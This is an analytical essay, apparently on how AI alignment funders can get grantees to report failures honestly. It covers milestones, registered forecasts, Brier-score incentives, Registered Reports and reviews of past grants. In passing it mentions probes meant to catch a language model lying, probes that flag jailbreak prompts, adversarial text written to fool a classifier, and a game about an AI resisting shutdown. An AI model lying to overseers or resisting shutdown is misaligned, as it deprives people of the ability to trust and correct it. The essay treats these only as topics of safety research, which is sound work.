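Researchers can game a result milestone by promising something they have nearly finished. ARPA-E's directors watched for this and could make later milestones harder when a team met one too easily, but that gives teams a reason not to beat their targets by too much. Researchers can game a decision milestone by writing a persuasive case for continuing, whatever the evidence. The funder can make this harder by agreeing with the researcher at the start which findings would lead them to continue, change or stop, and giving that list to the reviewer.

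Exploratory work often has no natural milestones because nobody knows the important steps in advance. A decision milestone works better here than a result milestone, since it requires only a date and an honest account of what the researcher has learned. "Continue, because two of the three obstacles now look solvable" could be a good answer. In very abstract work, however, even an expert may be unable to tell a justified decision to continue from an unjustified one. If reviewers catch fewer than 40% of the unjustified decisions, the payment in the example above no longer makes up for the expected loss at renewal.

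Frequent reviews can also push researchers towards work that produces something before the next meeting. ARPA-E took its model from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which has relied on strict milestones in some periods and given researchers more freedom in others. From 2001 to 2008, DARPA's director relied more on deadlines that ended a project if missed. Over the same period, DARPA's funding for academic researchers fell by half while its total budget stayed level. The director was also moving DARPA towards more applied research, so the deadlines may have had little to do with the fall.

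Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that taking control away from researchers might be expected to hinder exploration, but say that programme directors do much of the exploring instead, by choosing unusual projects and redirecting them as results arrive. This takes a lot of expert time, since an ARPA-E director could support roughly 20 projects, which means about 80 quarterly reviews a year. Alignment's few grantmakers would have to do this work as well as find and assess new projects.

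A single decision milestone would take much less of their time. A funder that tolerates early failure can set it for when the first serious evidence is expected, and judge the researcher's reasoning without requiring success. In the $300,000 example, that means one review in 18 months, instead of about six under ARPA-E's schedule or 18 under the Alignment Project's. For theory that no available reviewer can judge, the funder would do better to give the whole $300,000 without conditions and ask for an explanation if the researcher changes course.

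## Predictions about an agenda registered in advance

A reviewer can more easily judge a researcher's decision to continue an agenda if the researcher wrote down at the start what success would look like and how likely they thought it was. The researcher should also write down what they will do if the prediction turns out to be false, because otherwise they could carry on as before.

### What a researcher would register

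Suppose a researcher has 18 months of funding to develop probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag when it is probably lying. The agenda could help because an overseer might catch lies that look honest on the page. At the start of 2027, the researcher might register this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A probe that has learned only from lies about simple facts will catch at least 80% of the lies a much larger model tells in simulated business negotiations, and flag at most 1% of its honest statements. It will also catch more lies than a second model that just reads the conversation. |
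| Date | 31 December 2027 |
| Probability | 35% |
| Rule for settling it | A named researcher outside the group writes the test after the probe is finished and runs it once. If nobody has run it by the date, the claim counts as false. |
| If it is false | If the probe catches under half the lies, or does no better than the second model, stop work on probes and use the last six months to start a different agenda. Otherwise, make one more attempt lasting three months. |

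The comparison with a second model is needed because a probe that works well is still pointless if a cheaper method works just as well. The thresholds also have to allow for chance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and AI models design machine learning experiments. The strongest human experts first measured how much their results varied between runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation.

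Writing down a 35% chance of success gives the researcher some protection against outcome bias. A funder that accepted the figure has agreed that the probe will probably fail, so it will find it harder to treat failure as a sign of incompetence later. But researchers competing for a grant may inflate their estimates for fear that a rival will write 70%.

### Paying for accurate probabilities

A funder could discourage exaggeration by paying for accuracy. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the claim comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

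Suppose the researcher thinks the probe has a 20% chance. If they report 20%, they expect to score 0.64 a fifth of the time and 0.04 otherwise, an average of 0.16. If they report 70%, the average is 0.41. In general, someone who believes q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Their report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when they report what they believe.

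If the funder pays $20,000 minus $20,000 times the score, the researcher earns $16,800 on average with the honest forecast and $11,800 with the hopeful one, a difference of $5,000. But if the funder sees the forecast before deciding on a renewal, a forecast of 20% reveals the stall, which costs the researcher $30,000 in the renewal example. To offset that loss, the funder would have to raise both $20,000 figures to $120,000. The honest researcher would then collect about $100,800 on average, half the value of the renewal. A direct reward of $40,000 for reporting the stall would be much cheaper.

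Higher stakes also make it more profitable to game the score. A researcher who registers a prediction that is 99% certain expects a score of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for an honest 50% forecast on a question that matters. At $120,000 per unit, choosing the easy question is worth almost $29,000. The funder can prevent this by choosing the questions, or by paying only for beating an independent forecaster on the same question.

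Researchers can also influence the result. Someone whose experiment has an even chance of working could forecast 0%, make sure it fails and collect an extra $30,000. An outside tester can stop them from faking a success but can't make them try hard.

Scoring forecasts is therefore a weak way to get researchers to report bad news when their renewal depends on what they report. A small payment for accuracy could work if a third party kept the forecast sealed until after the renewal decision, but then the funder would learn of a stall too late to act on it. The rest of the registration may be more useful than the score, because a researcher who reports a stall can point to a test that both sides agreed on in advance. This distinguishes them from a weak applicant who never registered a serious test.

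### MIRI's predictions in 2016

Before the 2016 review of MIRI's research, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to forecast what the reviewers would say. He thought having the forecasts first might help the funder interpret the results. Soares (2016) published the reply in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. He gave the four written papers chances of 20%, 8%, 25% and 10% of getting a "good" from outside reviewers, and thought "meh" was the most likely verdict on three of them. He added that he hadn't thought very hard about the numbers.

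MIRI (2016) reported that the reviews mostly matched these predictions. But it had expected a poor reception whether or not it had made progress, because reviewers wouldn't have time for enough discussion. The predictions were therefore a weak test of its progress. Suppose reviewers had a 20% chance of being impressed if MIRI had made progress and a 15% chance if it hadn't. Someone who initially thought progress was 50% likely should lower that only to about 48% after a bad review. If the chances had been 80% and 20%, a bad review would have lowered it to 20%.

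MIRI may well have been right that the review was a poor test, and its objection is more convincing because MIRI raised it beforehand. Beckstead had also invited MIRI to suggest something better. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, such as talking to MIRI at length. A group that expects to fail a test regardless of its progress should be able to name another test that it would pass only if the work were going well.

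Soares did make one such forecast, giving a 70% chance that Christiano, one of the advisors, would see two of the papers together as legitimate progress on reasoning about uncertain mathematical statements. Outsiders can't check whether he was right, because Open Philanthropy published its advisors' reviews anonymously.

The forecasts about outside reviewers are hard to score too, because nobody defined "good". Soares gave a 10% chance to the one paper whose reviewer found it technically impressive. If that counts as "good" and the other three papers don't, his average Brier score is 0.23, barely better than saying 50% every time. If it counts as "meh", his score is an excellent 0.03.

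### How accurate are funders' own forecasts?

Open Philanthropy began recording numerical predictions about its grants in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. In the internal case for a grant, staff can include predictions such as that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. Prieto (2022) reviewed the results across all the funder's causes in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*

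By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready to score. They had marked 743 as true or false. The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that things staff called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. The main exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence. These came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them.

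The average Brier score was 0.217, modestly better than the 0.25 staff would have got by saying 50% every time. Staff judged their own uncertainty well but weren't very good at telling which things would happen. Prieto notes that they made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes, and more effort might have helped.

The person who made a prediction usually also scored it. Staff chose their own questions, and 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, many because staff waited until a renewal. Forecasters could also partly control some of the outcomes they predicted. One sample prediction gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, and making that prediction gives a grantmaker a small reason to recommend renewal.

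GiveWell, a charity evaluator that mostly funds global health programmes, describes a similar record of its own in *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). Of its 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, 198 had results. Events that staff thought unlikely happened slightly more often than they expected, and events they thought likely happened slightly less often. GiveWell couldn't settle some forecasts on time because they depended on its own analysis, which was late. For example, it had given a 60% chance that its estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but it hadn't updated the estimate by then. It also found that its staff and grantees were often too optimistic about timelines.

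So funders can keep a roughly calibrated record at little cost. But these forecasters weren't predicting whether their own work would fail, with their income depending on the answer. Alignment researchers in that position would probably be less accurate, or at least less candid.

### Registered Reports

Psychologists have tried a stronger arrangement, in which the reward doesn't depend on the result. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers collect data. If the question and methods are good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

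*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

Scheel and colleagues think the gap plausibly arose because the format reduces selective publication, false positives or both. Some of it could instead have come from the choice of studies. Researchers may prefer a Registered Report when they doubt the hypothesis, for instance when repeating someone else's surprising experiment, because a negative result is then likely and hard to publish elsewhere.

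The negative results don't seem to come from worse or less original research. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared Registered Reports with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity.

Registering a plan without the promise of publication may do much less. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that weren't preregistered. The share of positive results was not lower among the preregistered studies. Those studies had all earned a prize or badge for preregistration, so the sample may have missed registered studies that went badly and were never published.

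Together, these studies suggest that researchers need an advance promise of the reward more than a public record of their predictions. A funder could make a similar promise by approving a decisive experiment in advance and guaranteeing payment for running it properly. This resembles a decision milestone, except that the funder and researcher also agree beforehand on the method and what each result would mean.

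The promise would work well for the probe experiment above but badly for a whole agenda. Researchers writing a Registered Report can make only minor changes to the plan, and only with the editor's approval, but a researcher exploring a new area may learn in the first month that the planned experiment was designed around the wrong question. Most of the evidence also comes from psychology, where a negative result usually means that one hypothesis was wrong, not that someone should give up several years of work.

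### Forecasts from people and models with less at stake

A funder could get forecasts from outsiders whose income doesn't depend on the renewal, or from an AI model, instead of relying on the researcher's own.

AI models have recently become fairly good at predicting the results of machine learning experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), leading models without special training did no better than chance at picking which of two research ideas would work better. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues gave five newer models the different task of predicting how 269 proposed changes would affect a program's score on eight machine learning problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in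 results. These figures may overstate how well it would judge real proposals, because Bansal and colleagues had asked for half the changes to make the score worse.

The models didn't predict noticeably better results for their own ideas than other models did, which is encouraging for their use as independent forecasters. But they all underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, the best model typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. A funder that relied on these forecasts could undervalue the rare alignment project that would work extremely well.

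Language models predict the results of experiments much better when given past results. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gave a model records of earlier experiments in the same setting. Across five settings, the average correlation between its ranking of new experiments and their real ranking rose from 0.51 to 0.77. Records from other settings also helped, but less. A model that forecasts alignment experiments would therefore benefit from a shared record of past experiments, including failed ones.

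Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same project. The models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. When they made one model keep thinking between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. It may also have used its computing time more efficiently, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the model had also searched the literature more widely.

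All these experiments had a clear score and gave an answer fairly quickly, but an alignment agenda may have no clear score and give no quick answer. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could have been due to chance. For now, a funder could reasonably ask a model whether a particular probe will work on a larger network, but has much less reason to trust its answer about whether probes will make AI safer.

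Human outsiders can bet on research instead. In autumn 2025, *AI Safety Research Futarchy*, from the AI safety startup Geodesic, announced a trial in which prediction markets would choose three alignment projects from nine proposals for a mentoring programme. Traders would bet on what would happen if Geodesic selected each project. Geodesic would then pick the project with the best forecast in each of three groups and cancel the bets on the others.

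Participants in the markets predicted whether each project would produce a paper, get it into a major conference, earn ten citations within a year or attract enough upvotes on the forum LessWrong. These outcomes are easy to check, but a project can achieve all of them without making AI safer, and an excellent negative result might achieve none. One commenter worried that people would start chasing upvotes. Geodesic replied that it was using upvotes only to measure success and that researchers gained nothing extra from them. If a funder paid researchers according to these forecasts, however, they would gain from upvotes.

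### Agendas that are too vague to predict

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) studies forecasts made at least ten years ahead. One of the main problems was that people had often stated them too imprecisely to judge. Alignment agendas have the same problem over much shorter periods.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's research group, studies heuristic arguments, which make a mathematical claim plausible without proving it. ARC hopes to use them to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Its main open problem was finding a formal method that accepts good heuristic arguments and rejects bad ones. Manifold's *Will the problem of heuristic arguments still be an open problem* let people bet play money on whether the problem would still be open by 2026.

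The market resolved yes in January 2026, after an ARC researcher confirmed that nobody had solved the problem. That was easy to judge, but some possible solutions would have been harder. One commenter described three: one that worked only for finite objects, a more general one that might be too slow to use, and one that was both general and fast. Only the last would definitely have counted as solving the problem. Another commenter asked what would happen if Christiano gave up on the approach, and was told that the problem would still count as open. The market could therefore have resolved yes even if the agenda had ended.

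It also couldn't show progress short of a solution. One researcher at ARC wrote that in 2025 the group was making conceptual and theoretical progress at the fastest pace they had seen since 2022. If that was right, a funder that treated "still open" as "stalled" would have been mistaken.

A broader question doesn't solve the problem. Manifold's *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* is closer to what a funder wants to know. Its creator concedes that "substantial advance" is somewhat vague and lists several results that would count. One is a public statement from Christiano that the research had substantially advanced alignment, so the head of the agenda could settle the question himself. Another is that the agenda fails but leads to something else valuable. That is a sensible way to judge research, but a funder couldn't tell from a yes whether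 to renew the original agenda.

Forecasts work better for agendas that make practical claims. In May 2024, Stephen Casper, a critic of some interpretability research, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. He was 99% sure that Anthropic would ask people whether the concepts it found looked sensible. After the paper came out, Casper wrote in *EIS XIII* (2024) that it was full of brilliant experiments but had fallen short of his expectations. Only the first three predictions had come true, according to Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

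One paper is a poor test of an agenda, since a lab may publish each good result separately. The Manifold question gave researchers a year to achieve at least eight of the ten, and it resolved no. This was useful evidence about how far the technique had come. Casper could be blunt because he wasn't asking anyone to renew a grant for that work.

For a theory agenda, the most useful forecast may be about the researcher's own judgement. A researcher might give a 60% chance that in 18 months they will still consider the agenda the best use of their time, and list the obstacles they expect to have overcome by then. The researcher controls the answer, so a funder shouldn't pay for its accuracy. But if the researcher has overcome none of the obstacles and still wants to continue, the funder can ask about the specific obstacles on the list.

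## Paying for published reports of failure

When a researcher tells a funder which obstacles made an agenda fail, usually no one else hears the explanation. A public failure report could save months for anyone about to run into the same obstacles. But writing one takes the author's time and may hurt their reputation, while readers get nearly all the benefit, so researchers write too few of these reports.

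### Why researchers keep failures to themselves

*Scientific Utopia* (Nosek, Spies and Motyl, 2012) describes a study in which Nosek and Motyl's data from 1,979 people seemed to show that political extremists judge shades of grey less accurately than moderates. Before submitting a paper, they repeated the study with 1,300 people and the effect vanished. They lost a striking result just as Motyl was preparing to look for a job. They admit that a researcher in that position could conclude that it's better never to repeat a study.

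Funding makes this worse. "You do not go to a [grant] body with a negative result," said one person interviewed for *Barriers to and facilitators of interventions to counter publication bias*. Bik (2024) points out in *Publishing negative results is good for science* that when negative results go unpublished, other scientists repeat the failed work, and reviews that pool published studies are biased.

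Funders don't always want to hear about failure. In *Below the Surface*, Sobkowicz (2026) describes asking funding agencies how many of their projects had failed to deliver the promised breakthroughs. The usual answers were "none" and that the agency didn't provide such information. This is one scientist's experience, but the explanation is plausible: the researcher, the university and the agency all look better if the final report describes a success.

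### What a useful report contains

A useful report starts with the original claim, preferably in the words of the grant proposal, so readers can see what the researchers expected. It describes what they tried, including versions that nearly worked, and gives the evidence. It explains why they stopped, because "the method fails" and "we ran out of money" should lead readers to different conclusions. It also covers what might still work and includes any code, data or tools that others could reuse.

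### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a report with nearly all these parts. It concerned sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few "latents". Researchers hope each latent stands for one concept. Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers had mostly judged the method by how accurately it reconstructed the original activity. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to know whether it helped with a practical task.

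They tried to detect harmful requests, even those that included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past a model's refusals. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different sources and used jailbreaks absent from the training data. They expected a probe using only a few latents to perform best on the new prompts, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

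Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the raw activity scored 0.999 on the new prompts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Probes that used a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also seemed to discard relevant information, since a linear probe on their reconstruction of the activity scored about 0.05 lower on the new prompts than a linear probe on the raw activity.

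Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone wouldn't have made them pivot, but other tests had also gone badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried the method on 113 classification problems. They chose the best probe for each problem from a set of ordinary methods, then chose again with autoencoder probes added to the set. They chose an autoencoder probe for only 14 problems, and adding these probes slightly lowered average performance. The autoencoder probes gave no consistent advantage when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. The confirmation wasn't fully independent, because two members of the DeepMind team co-wrote the paper.

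A follow-up post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, shows how easily the paper could have reported a success. When autoencoder probes could use a whole passage instead of only its last token (roughly, its last word), the share of problems on which they outperformed ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole passage, that share fell to 8.7%. If nobody had published the second comparison, another team could have wasted months pursuing the first improvement.

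The DeepMind report also specified what might still work. Autoencoders had helped the team notice that questions appeared only in its harmless examples, a flaw that could have misled every probe. The team still thought the method was useful for exploring unexplained behaviour in models, and said it might return to it if someone made progress on the main problems. Meanwhile, it moved to other work, such as studying how models change during training.

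In December 2025, *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* described a broader change in the team's approach. The team had stopped trying to explain completely how networks work, and would start from practical problems and try simple methods first. It thought it had made "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 autoencoder research by measuring reconstruction instead of usefulness. It now aims to get good evidence on a new direction within two weeks, and to drop it if nothing suggests it will work.

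These researchers could safely be frank because they had salaries and no grant renewal depended on the report. They also got some credit for it. The online forum LessWrong featured the first report partly because it gave negative results, and a long-standing critic of the field thanked the team for the second, adding that "most people pivot quietly." Kantamneni and colleagues published their negative result at a leading machine learning conference. A less famous group might not get the same attention.

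### Reports from people who lived on grants

Redwood Research depended on grants when it published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* in September 2022. It had trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt, using examples that contractors had written to fool it. Redwood wanted a classifier with no failures that anyone could find, and admitted that the project "fell well short" of that goal. The training hadn't reduced failures on randomly chosen text. One researcher took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode, and the classifier gave it a 0.1% chance of describing an injury.

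Redwood also regretted that its first announcement had been too positive, and added a note to it. But it didn't claim to have shown that adversarial training can't work, because its own poor choices could explain the result. It planned to continue with simpler tasks, so the report described a failed project within an agenda that Redwood left only later.

The report doesn't seem to have hurt Redwood. Open Philanthropy had renewed its support the month before and made another grant in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, gave detailed feedback on the report.

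Individuals have less to fall back on. Richard Möhn spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher, including nine months on money from Paul Christiano, and described the attempt in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020). The post sets out what an independent researcher needs, beginning with funding, and says that nobody else should have acted differently. According to Möhn's website, it became Möhn's most popular article on LessWrong, but popularity doesn't provide an income. Another founder spent about 18 months trying to automate safety research, failed to win grants, published a blunt closing report in 2026 and took contract work.

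None of these authors was waiting for a renewal decision when they published. Redwood had just received its money, and the other two had stopped asking for funding. MIRI also still had money when it reported its failure. The renewal example would lead us to expect this, though a few cases can't establish a rule.

### Four ways to pay

Writing a good report might take a month, which at $80,000 a year costs the researcher about $7,000. In the renewal example, that raises the reward needed to get a researcher to reveal a hidden stall from $30,000 to about $37,000, and the reward that would tempt someone with a healthy agenda from $70,000 to about $77,000. The table shows what funders would need to offer with each kind of payment.

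| Way to pay | Needed to persuade someone hiding a stall | Would tempt someone with a healthy agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Final instalment for any published account | No amount works | No amount |
| Final instalment after a reviewer checks the account | More than $75,000 | No amount |
| Write-up grant, for failures only | More than $37,000 | More than $77,000 |
| Prize with a one-in-ten chance of winning | More than $370,000 | More than $770,000 |
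| Credit at the next application | Chance of renewal above 63% | Chance of renewal above 83% |

A funder who pays a final instalment on publication, whatever the result, gets accounts from researchers who have already decided to stop. The payment doesn't reward honesty, because a hopeful account earns the same money, as it does with an unchecked decision milestone. The $75,000 figure assumes a reviewer as accurate as the one in the milestone example. The month spent writing doesn't change the comparison, because everyone has to write an account.

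A write-up grant of $7,000 would only cover the author's time. That is far too little to persuade researchers to disclose a stall they are hiding, but it could be enough for someone like Möhn who is leaving anyway. Departing researchers may need a separate scheme, because the Long-Term Future Fund has closed, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and the new Transformative AI Fund supports early-stage projects. For work on preventing social and health problems, *Promoting Learning from Null or Negative Results in Prevention Science Trials* proposes a protected "decommission fund" for established programmes that turn out to have no future.

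Prizes can attract reports on work the funder never supported, and judges can read the finished report before any money is paid. But a researcher worried about next year's rent won't give up a likely grant renewal for a one-in-ten chance at a prize, even a very large one. Judges may also prefer reports about famous agendas, even though a modest report on an obscure one could be the only warning that it doesn't work.

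Credit at the next application is the only one of these that can outweigh the loss at renewal without a large cash payment. *Ending publication bias* (2025) suggests that funders try requiring a one-page summary of null findings and of questions the researchers planned to study but dropped. Reviewers of later applications could read this summary, but the funder would have to tell them how to use it in giving credit. Credit is also worth nothing to someone leaving the field, and other funders may not honour it.

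*Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, a simulation of competing laboratories, gives some reason to base credit for reports of failure on the quality of the work. When funders chose laboratories by publication record or at random, publishing negative results reduced false findings only if those results earned nearly as much prestige as positive ones. When funders chose laboratories for careful methods, publishing even a few negative results reduced false findings. The simulation modeled false findings, so it can't show whether researchers would abandon stalled agendas sooner.

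Weak applicants could still profit from claiming that their agenda has stalled, but having to publish should deter some of them, since outsiders can run the code and compare the report with the original proposal. A sensible funder would pay the $7,000 to anyone who finishes a competent report, but give credit at renewal only after a reviewer has checked the evidence.

### Medical trials and the duty to report

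There is little evidence on what happens when funders pay for negative results, but medicine has tried requiring that they be reported. A 2007 American law made the sponsors of many drug trials post their results on a public register. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials behind newly approved psychiatric and neurological drugs. All 41 trials covered by the law had posted results, compared with only 10 of the 101 that weren't covered. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, 10 went unpublished and 7 were published with a misleading interpretation. There were only six such trials under the law, and all were published, one with a misleading interpretation.

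Researchers with no legal duty to post results do much worse. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, by October 2020, the universities had 1,468 trials with overdue results on the American register. The law applied to only four of these trials. About 90% of all the trials that were due had no results there and weren't legally required to have any, although the World Health Organization's guidance called for it.

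Even a law doesn't guarantee good reports. Regulators have been able to fine offenders since a 2016 rule, yet *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* (2025) still describes underreporting as a problem. Reports can also be inaccurate. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy between the register and the paper in 74% of the late-stage trials it examined from leading journals.

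The British figures suggest that merely encouraging people to report won't achieve much. An alignment funder can't fine anyone, but it can hold back a final instalment. It would find compliance harder to judge than a medical regulator does, because a drug trial has a planned outcome and an end date, while an alignment agenda can fade away without anyone deciding that it has finished.

### Staged failures, early obituaries and secrets

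Paying for failure reports gives researchers a reason to stage failures. A researcher could make a weak attempt at a difficult problem and write a thoughtful account of why it failed, or split one failure into three reports. The funder can limit payment to one report per agenda and ask for the original proposal and dated records of the work. A report that blames only the method deserves more suspicion than one like Redwood's, which admits that the researchers may have been at fault.

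An honest report can still be wrong about the agenda. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even perfect sparse autoencoders might not beat ordinary probes in DeepMind's test, so the result was weak evidence about whether the autoencoders had found the right concepts. In 2026 Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in *Position* that sparse autoencoders may be weak at detecting concepts researchers already know about but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. On the other side, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four versions on artificial data with known features, and three of them found only 7–9% of those features. This debate was possible only because DeepMind had described its test in detail. A funder should be quicker to publish a report than to close an agenda on the strength of that report alone, and could set aside a little money for someone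 to argue against its conclusion.

Some findings are better kept private. A report on a failed safeguard could show attackers how to get past it, and one on a training method could help companies build more capable AI. In these cases, the funder could pay the same amount for a confidential report and publish only a notice that the work has ended. Someone other than the researcher should decide when this applies, because researchers with thin evidence could otherwise claim that their failures are too dangerous to share.

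The hardest cost to remove is the harm to the author's next application to another funder. If a public report lowered the chance of a $200,000 grant by five percentage points, it would cost the author another $10,000 on average. The reward needed to persuade someone hiding a stall to report it would then rise from $37,000 to $47,000. A funder can cover the difference, but it could also reduce the stigma by requiring every grantee, including the successful ones, to publish a final account. Reviewers at other funders would then have to read the account to learn whether the work had failed.

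## Reviewing past grants and rewarding sound decisions

If every grantee publishes a final account, a funder can later use these accounts to judge which failed projects were good bets. Researchers would have less to fear from reporting that their work had stalled if they expected credit for a sensible attempt that failed.

### How to run a review

The funder first selects either every grant from a given year or a random sample to review. Staff who choose from memory will mostly pick successes and scandals. A funder that reviews grants only when recipients reapply will miss everyone who left the field.

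Someone then collects what people knew when the grant was made, including the application, the reviewers' notes and any forecasts. One reviewer judges the result. Another, who sees only these records, judges the decision to make the grant and estimates how likely success looked at the time. If the researcher later changed course, a reviewer judges that decision too, using only the evidence available by then.

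Finally, the funder decides how the review affects the recipient. A favourable verdict on a researcher's decisions would counter outcome bias, and could justify raising the chance of renewal from 45% to 65%, the increase that made honesty in the researcher's interest in the renewal example. Researchers would have to know in advance that they could earn this credit, and the funder would have to reach its verdict before deciding on renewal.

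It is hard to keep the second reviewer from knowing the result. Interpretability researchers, for example, already know what happened to sparse autoencoders. The funder can partly avoid this problem by writing down its reasons and its estimate of the project's chance of success when it makes the grant.

### Why results are a poor guide to decisions

Suppose a funder makes 50 grants, each with a 20% chance of a large success. About ten will succeed, and a reviewer who scores by outcome will mark the other 40 as mistakes, although all 50 were equally good bets. If the funder renews only the ten winners, it chooses between equally good researchers by luck, and the other 40 have a reason to propose something safer next time.

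In five experiments, Baron and Hershey (1988, *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*) had students read about medical decisions or gambles and how they turned out. The students understood that they had all the information the decision maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when the outcome was good. Those who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the same bias. Telling reviewers to ignore results therefore probably won't be enough to prevent this bias.

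A grant reviewer usually knows less than the students did, so the result is some evidence of whether the decision was sound. Suppose a reviewer thinks a grant was equally likely to have been a sound bet with a 20% chance of success or a poor one with a 5% chance. A success should raise the reviewer's confidence that the bet was sound from 50% to 80%, but a failure should lower it only to 46%. Even three failures by the same researcher should lower it only to 37%. Ten failures would lower it to 15%, but few alignment researchers will ever receive ten grants.

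### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grantees

The best-known public review of past grants in AI safety is Sempere (2021), *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which covers the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Sempere searched Google and two online forums for each recipient, at least two years after the grant. Sempere contacted few people, aiming to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time.

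| Verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40% and found it intuitively disappointing, but noted that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The rate depends heavily on how one counts the six grants with little information, which account for 36% of the money. Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or exceeded expectations, or 65% excluding those six. Sempere first assumed that recipients who had left no trace online had failed, but some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

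The categories compare results with expectations, and none is for recipients who changed their plans. A researcher who dropped a bad agenda after three months and did something useful could have been placed in almost any category. One of the two verdicts that Sempere published in full involves a small change. A community centre in Moscow had received $50,000 and later moved its events online. Sempere judged it to be as successful as expected because the case for its impact was much the same as before.

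Sempere kept nearly all the other verdicts private, showing them only to some of the fund's managers. Most recipients had probably taken reasonable risks, and a public verdict of failure could hurt them, especially if it was wrong. Private verdicts protect researchers from unfair blame, but they also prevent someone who failed after a sound attempt from showing the verdict to another funder. The original funder could let recipients decide whether to publish their own verdicts.

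Sempere also found that people with prior experience of the work they proposed did significantly better. A funder that applied this finding mechanically would mark down every researcher who switches to a new agenda.

### Later reviews

The fund went on to make more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which ran it. Sempere's review covered fewer than 3% of them.

*Review of Past Grants*, a forum post from 2024, examined another grant. In July 2022 the fund had given a small company $100,000 to make a video game about why an AI might resist being switched off. Almost two years later, the author could find no sign of the game. The fund manager who had evaluated the application agreed that this made the grant "bad in-retrospect", but pointed out that most early-stage projects produce nothing and that money had been unusually plentiful at the time. Both points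 concern whether the decision was reasonable, which can't be determined from the game's absence.

Another fund manager said in the same discussion that recipients often asked to use their money for something else, or to return it when they had underperformed or wanted to stop early. The manager was reluctant to demand money back for poor progress unless both sides had agreed beforehand on what counted as poor progress. No one has published a count of these requests or a record of how those recipients fared when they next applied.

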